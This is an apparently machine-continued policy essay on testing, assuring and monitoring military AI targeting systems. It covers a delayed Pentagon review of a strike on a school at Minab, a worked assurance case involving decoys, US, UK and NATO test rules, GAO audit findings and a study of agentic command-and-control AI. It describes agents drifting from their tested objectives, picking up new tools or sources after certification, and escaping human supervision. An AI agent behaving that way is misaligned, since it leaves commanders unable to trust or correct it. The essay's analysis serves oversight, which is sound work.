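Testers can learn from an inquiry only if they can read it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Sources said that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although there was no final decision on timing. Publicly, the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

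A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone this deadline by describing the investigation as unfinished, so a deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. The committee would also need the technical annexes, since a public summary might not include the software version or the warnings that officers saw.

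The Pentagon's own ability to learn from such strikes is also in question, and its inspector general reviewed the civilian-harm programme in May 2026. Specialists in civilian harm advise on targets, and they also know which reports of deaths investigators have checked and where the records are. One person can't do the work of ten during a campaign of more than 1,000 strikes a day, and is likely to deal with the best-known incidents first. Smaller errors would then go unrecorded, leaving the army with too few confirmed cases to test later whether a new version of its software avoids such errors.

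Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in 2026 that the command was focusing on reducing civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on this with technical experts and foreign allies. It would be more useful to keep, for every strike, the intelligence that officers had at the time, the software's output, and what investigators later establish about the site. Testers could then rerun old decisions with new software to see whether it would have flagged the school at Minab, and how many genuine naval buildings it would have flagged by mistake.

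## Audits, test rules and the decision to field

The analyst's note about the school at Minab sat in one tool while officers approved targets from another. Test results can be overlooked in the same way. A red team may know which tarpaulin hides a truck, and a trial may have found the pace at which officers stop catching errors, but these results protect people only if they reach the person who decides whether to field the system, who usually works outside the test organisation. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish testing and evaluation from the determination to field, which weighs the results together with military need, cost and schedule. Lawyers may also have to review the system.

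### An assurance case for one system

An assurance case puts test results into a form the decision-maker can check. It consists of a claim, evidence and an argument, which has to explain why evidence from a test supports a claim about real use. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that have a claim and plenty of evidence but no sound argument, because they look convincing and nobody examines whether the evidence supports the claim.

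The following invented case is for software that marks buildings as possible command posts, so that officers can decide where to send a drone for a closer look. The claim is:

*During March, in the towns of one river district, at least 70 percent of the buildings that the software marks are military. This holds only if the software has drone video less than a day old and a building file less than three months old, and if the enemy has no more than 20 false command posts in the district.*

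A claim this narrow specifies the sensor, the place, the age of the data and the deception the testers assumed. Four pieces of evidence support it. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends also listing "defeaters", facts that would undermine the case.

| Evidence (invented) | Result | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of 300 random marks in the district, made with a current file | 270 correct (90%) | The checkers relied on the software's own file |
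| Test with a file aged by three months | Precision falls by 5 points | Buildings now change use faster than in the test |
| Red team puts radio masts on empty houses | The software marks all of them | The enemy has a trick that the team did not try |
| Intelligence estimate of enemy decoys | At most 20 | The estimate is wrong |

In the argument, a measured precision of 90 percent supports a claim of only 70 percent. With a sample of 300, chance alone could mean that the true precision is as low as 86 percent. An older file lowers that by another 5 points to 81 percent, or 162 correct marks out of 200. The red team showed that false masts fool the software, so the calculation also includes all 20 decoys, as if the software had marked every one. That makes 220 marks, of which 162, or 74 percent, are correct.

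A commander who saw only the 90 percent would expect one wrong mark in ten, but the case supports closer to one in four. That accuracy may be good enough for choosing where to send a drone, but it is far too low for choosing what to bomb. The claim also does not cover headquarters that the software fails to mark, so the commander needs a separate case for those.

Setting out the argument also shows that the number of decoys matters most. If the enemy has 60 decoys instead of 20, precision could fall to 162 out of 260, or 62 percent, which would make the claim false even though every test result was still correct. The army should therefore put effort into counting decoys, a priority it would not have identified from a longer list of test scores.

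The approval should end on March 31, or earlier if the developers change the software, scouts find a twenty-first decoy, or most of the population moves. Even a month may be too long, since Ukrainian commanders said drone operations change every two to three weeks.

The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, become hard to manage for complex systems, and provide no easy way to calculate how confident to be in the case as a whole. A developer who writes the case for its own product also has a reason to leave out defeaters, so it makes sense to have a red team attack the document as well as the software.

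### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's testing policies are mandatory, while its guidance is generally optional, as GAO explains in a December 2025 report. Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are policies, and the two guidebooks the Pentagon published in 2025 are guidance.

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and it requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The September 2025 guidebook reprints the directive's test rules, which are meant to provide enough confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. They require realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testers must repeatedly check that the weapon can survive cyber attack, and they must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.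 After fielding, the armed service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

These rules do not mention decoys or old intelligence. They require AI to be robust "according to design requirements", so a weapon that attacks inflatable tanks could still pass if its requirements do not cover such decoys.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers more kinds of software and is more specific about deception. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and applies to AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon acquires, whether or not they are weapons. Its main duties are:

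- Testers must keep back an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It should resemble real operations, allow for false or erroneous inputs, and include cases unlike the training data.
- Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the AI.
- Testers must evaluate the AI together with its users, including whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour.
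- Test organisations must help detect changes in the incoming data after fielding, and support a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
- The programme manager must set criteria that will trigger new tests once the system is in use.

Together these duties would have exposed many of the faults in earlier examples, such as a radar recogniser that had learned the background. The manual still has two large gaps. It requires testers to report figures such as precision but sets no minimum, so a system with 49 percent precision could meet every duty. It also excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, until test procedures for it mature.

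The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. The September guidebook warns that simulated enemies may not behave like real ones. It recommends using red teams to test systems after fielding as well as before, because many of the worst failures are too rare to appear in earlier tests. It also recommends that officials write down before deployment how much risk they will accept.

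A case in the September guidebook shows that optional safety checks can matter as much as mandatory ones. After an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network had been through its mandatory safety processes, a team of experts carried out an extra hazard analysis. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

None of these documents clearly covers a language model that recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover it unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon. The manual leaves it out because it is generative, and the September guidebook leaves it out because it does not act physically. The February guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions. The Pentagon's AI office has been developing guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times, but optional guidance would not fill a gap in the binding rules.

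It is also uncertain how far the binding rules still apply in practice. The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board in January 2026 that can waive test requirements not imposed by statute. The board cannot waive the statutory requirement that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes. But it could presumably let a programme skip the secret test data or the poisoning attack, because those requirements come from the manual, which is not a statute.

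### Britain and NATO

Britain's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow, so its status is similar to that of the American manual. NATO relies on six principles of responsible use that its members adopted in 2021. The principle on reliability calls for testing and assurance within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, but leaves certification to established NATO or national procedures. An officer in a joint headquarters could therefore receive marks from two allies' systems that had passed quite different tests.

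The United States and Britain have also endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. According to the September guidebook, 58 states have endorsed it, not including Russia, China, Iran or India. The declaration sets no pass mark for the tests and provides no inspectors to check whether states carried them out.

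### What the auditors found

It is easier to check whether American programmes follow their own principles, because GAO can question the people who run them. Its report of October 14, 2026 examined 10 of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon was building with AI. They included tools that identify targets and process surveillance, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. GAO surveyed an official about each project and compared the answers with six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets were not rules but that people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

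| GAO's finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said that requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know if monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Incomplete efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

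The six teams that identified risks may be the better-run ones, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The other four may have safe projects, or may not have looked. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because without it nobody would notice when an approval no longer fits the conditions. Some projects were at an early stage, though, so their teams may not have planned that far ahead.

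Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the other 300, and GAO selected them rather than drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 percent of all projects. The officials were also describing their own work. Their answers show whether teams had begun to follow a process, but not how often their software was wrong.

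The staffing figures need no such caution, because GAO got them for the whole division. The division is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon set up under a 2021 memo to strengthen and integrate its work on data and AI (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The division organises the meetings of the department's responsible AI council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, such as developing guidance on generative AI, had prevented the division from doing this. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that four parts of the department had problems during that gap that shared advice could have eased.

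GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, according to KJZZ. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring.

GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing covered policy rather than individual AI projects. Between August 2023 and December 2025, its auditors compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies. These were involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and getting continual feedback from users. The auditors also visited three military test organisations and reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes. Neither the policies nor the programmes' documents reflected the four practices.

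That report is relevant to AI mainly for its findings on delay. The Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. GAO says the problems in testing that programmes often blame for delays usually just show that the original plan was too optimistic. Its remedy is to involve testers earlier, when faults are still cheap to fix.

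### Agents that change after the test

The Pentagon is buying systems that are harder to test. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could fulfil such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented test practices, interviewed experts, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices rely on, all of which AI agents weaken.

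| What established tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can set bounds on what the system might do | It works out its own steps towards a goal |
| Testers know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to query |
| It connects to a fixed set of other systems | It can pick new tools, or gain subordinate agents after certification |
| Repeated runs behave alike | Each step feeds the next, so small differences can grow |
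| Test results stay valid | Its memory changes even when nobody updates the software |
| Its objective stays the same | The objective may shift under operational pressure |
| Parts that pass separately will work together | Two agents can each give a valid answer that conflicts with the other's |
| A person can supervise it | It leaves less time to intervene and is harder to understand |

A change in an agent's information sources after testing weakens the argument in its assurance case. For example, an agent might pass a test in March using three databases, then in April find a fourth, which holds a membership list from ten years ago, and begin to consult it. The test result is still genuine and the claim has not changed, but the test is no longer good evidence for the claim because the agent now works from different information.

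Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim, such as that an agent is reliable in command and control. They think testing could support four kinds of narrower claim if the methods mature.

Testers can make four kinds of claim about an AI agent. The first is that it works acceptably within a bounded mission, such as finding fuel depots in one province from five named databases. The second is about how the agent reaches its answers. Testers would check every query and tool it used, because it could correctly identify a command post from a report about a different building, and then fail the next time. The third relies on limits that software enforces while the agent runs. For example, a separate program could refuse to pass on any target whose file is more than three months old, whatever the agent recommends. The fourth is about how much the agent's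 answers vary. If testers give it the same file 100 times, an officer can rely on the ranking more if the same building comes top in 95 runs than if it comes top in 55, although stable answers can still be wrong.

The study has limits as a basis for judging Agent Network. It reviews published methods and works through five illustrative scenarios, so it does not measure how often any fielded agent makes a mistake. It identifies human supervision as a problem but does not assess ways of testing it, because that requires experiments on people, which the reviewed practices did not include. Yet the Pentagon's public assurances rely heavily on human oversight. A commander who wanted to know whether her staff could catch an agent's errors would have to run a trial with planted errors.

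### Monitoring and the end of an approval

If a system can change after it is tested, a single decision to field it is not enough. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field as ongoing. Each approval has conditions that end it and a named owner who accepts the remaining uncertainty. Someone then has to notice when those conditions arise.

The best check is to keep measuring precision. In the river district, investigators could take 40 random marks each week, use independent evidence to establish what each building was, and review the approval if eight or more marks were wrong. If precision stayed at 90 percent, chance errors would trigger a review in about 4 percent of weeks. If it had fallen to 70 percent, the check would trigger a review in 94 percent of weeks.

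Forty investigations a week take work, and when the target is a person rather than a building, the truth may take months to emerge. In the meantime, armies can watch for signs that don't require ground truth, such as a change in the number of marks per day or in the age of the files behind them. These signs are ambiguous, since marks may fall by half because the enemy has left or because he has begun using camouflage netting. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but steady figures do not show that the system still works, because a system that keeps making the same error can also produce steady figures.

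When approval for the software ends, staff also need another way to do the work. The manual requires a way to return to an earlier version, which helps when an update caused the fault. It doesn't help when the enemy has adapted, because the earlier version is likely to be fooled too. Staff must then be able to work without the software, which they can do only if they have kept practising.

### The dispute over speed

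Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the United States cannot wait for long approvals. He said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's AI strategy, released that month, set up the waiver board and required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The memorandum of June 5 repeated that target. In November 2025 Hegseth had ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

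In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff roughly in half within seven days. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to War on the Rocks. Under the manual, programmes on that list must submit their test plans to the office for review, so a programme that leaves the list probably loses the most independent review of its plans.

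The case for speed is serious. While an army tests new software, its soldiers keep using older methods, which also kill people by mistake. A 12-year wait makes no sense for a model that its maker replaces every few months, and neither does the 12 to 18 months it can take to authorise software for government networks. In Ukraine, a drone that resisted last year's jamming could be useless by the time a long test programme certified it. Even critics accept part of this argument. War on the Rocks, for example, calls the removal of many barriers long overdue.

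Delaying software to test it can do harm, but nobody can tell whether skipping the test would prevent that harm without knowing how the software would perform. Suppose analysts without the software wrongly approve 10 civilian buildings a month as targets. If the software would cut that to six, a six-month test would result in 24 more mistakes than fielding it immediately. If the software would raise the number to 14, fielding it without the test would result in 24 extra mistakes over the same six months.

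The evidence officials can cite is mostly about volume. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Those numbers show that AI can help an army strike faster, but they don't measure how many of the targets were correct. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon also missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not said how the projects are going.

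Critics mainly argue that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without the means to check what it adopts. On May 1, 2026, it raised the number of companies that may supply frontier models to its most classified networks from one to eight, with no matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. The June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts, but it put no office in charge of assurance and directed no money to it. War on the Rocks adds that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that the vendors provide.

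The evidence of reduced testing capacity is strong, because the staff cuts and empty posts are on record. The evidence of resulting harm is much weaker. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark, HalluLens, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Answering such questions is a different task from summarising a target file, and newer models may do better. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. Nobody has published an error rate for a model that the Pentagon fielded under the 30-day target, so neither critics nor officials can show whether haste has made its systems less accurate.

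The dispute would be easier to settle if the two sides argued about particular tests instead of testing in general, because many tests fit into 30 days. A computer can run a new model overnight on a fixed set of old cases and on last year's intelligence file. An officer needs about 33 hours, roughly one working week, to judge 400 cases with planted errors at five minutes each, and 20 officers can do it at the same time. A red team could have two weeks, although DARPA's plans for SABER assume that such teams keep improving for nine months.

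Independently checking several hundred marked buildings in the area of operations is the hardest test to fit into 30 days, because someone has to find out what each building really was. It is also the most important test for a target list. The Pentagon could meet its 30-day goal by releasing a new model for tasks such as searching and summarising documents, and wait for the field check before letting the model recommend targets.
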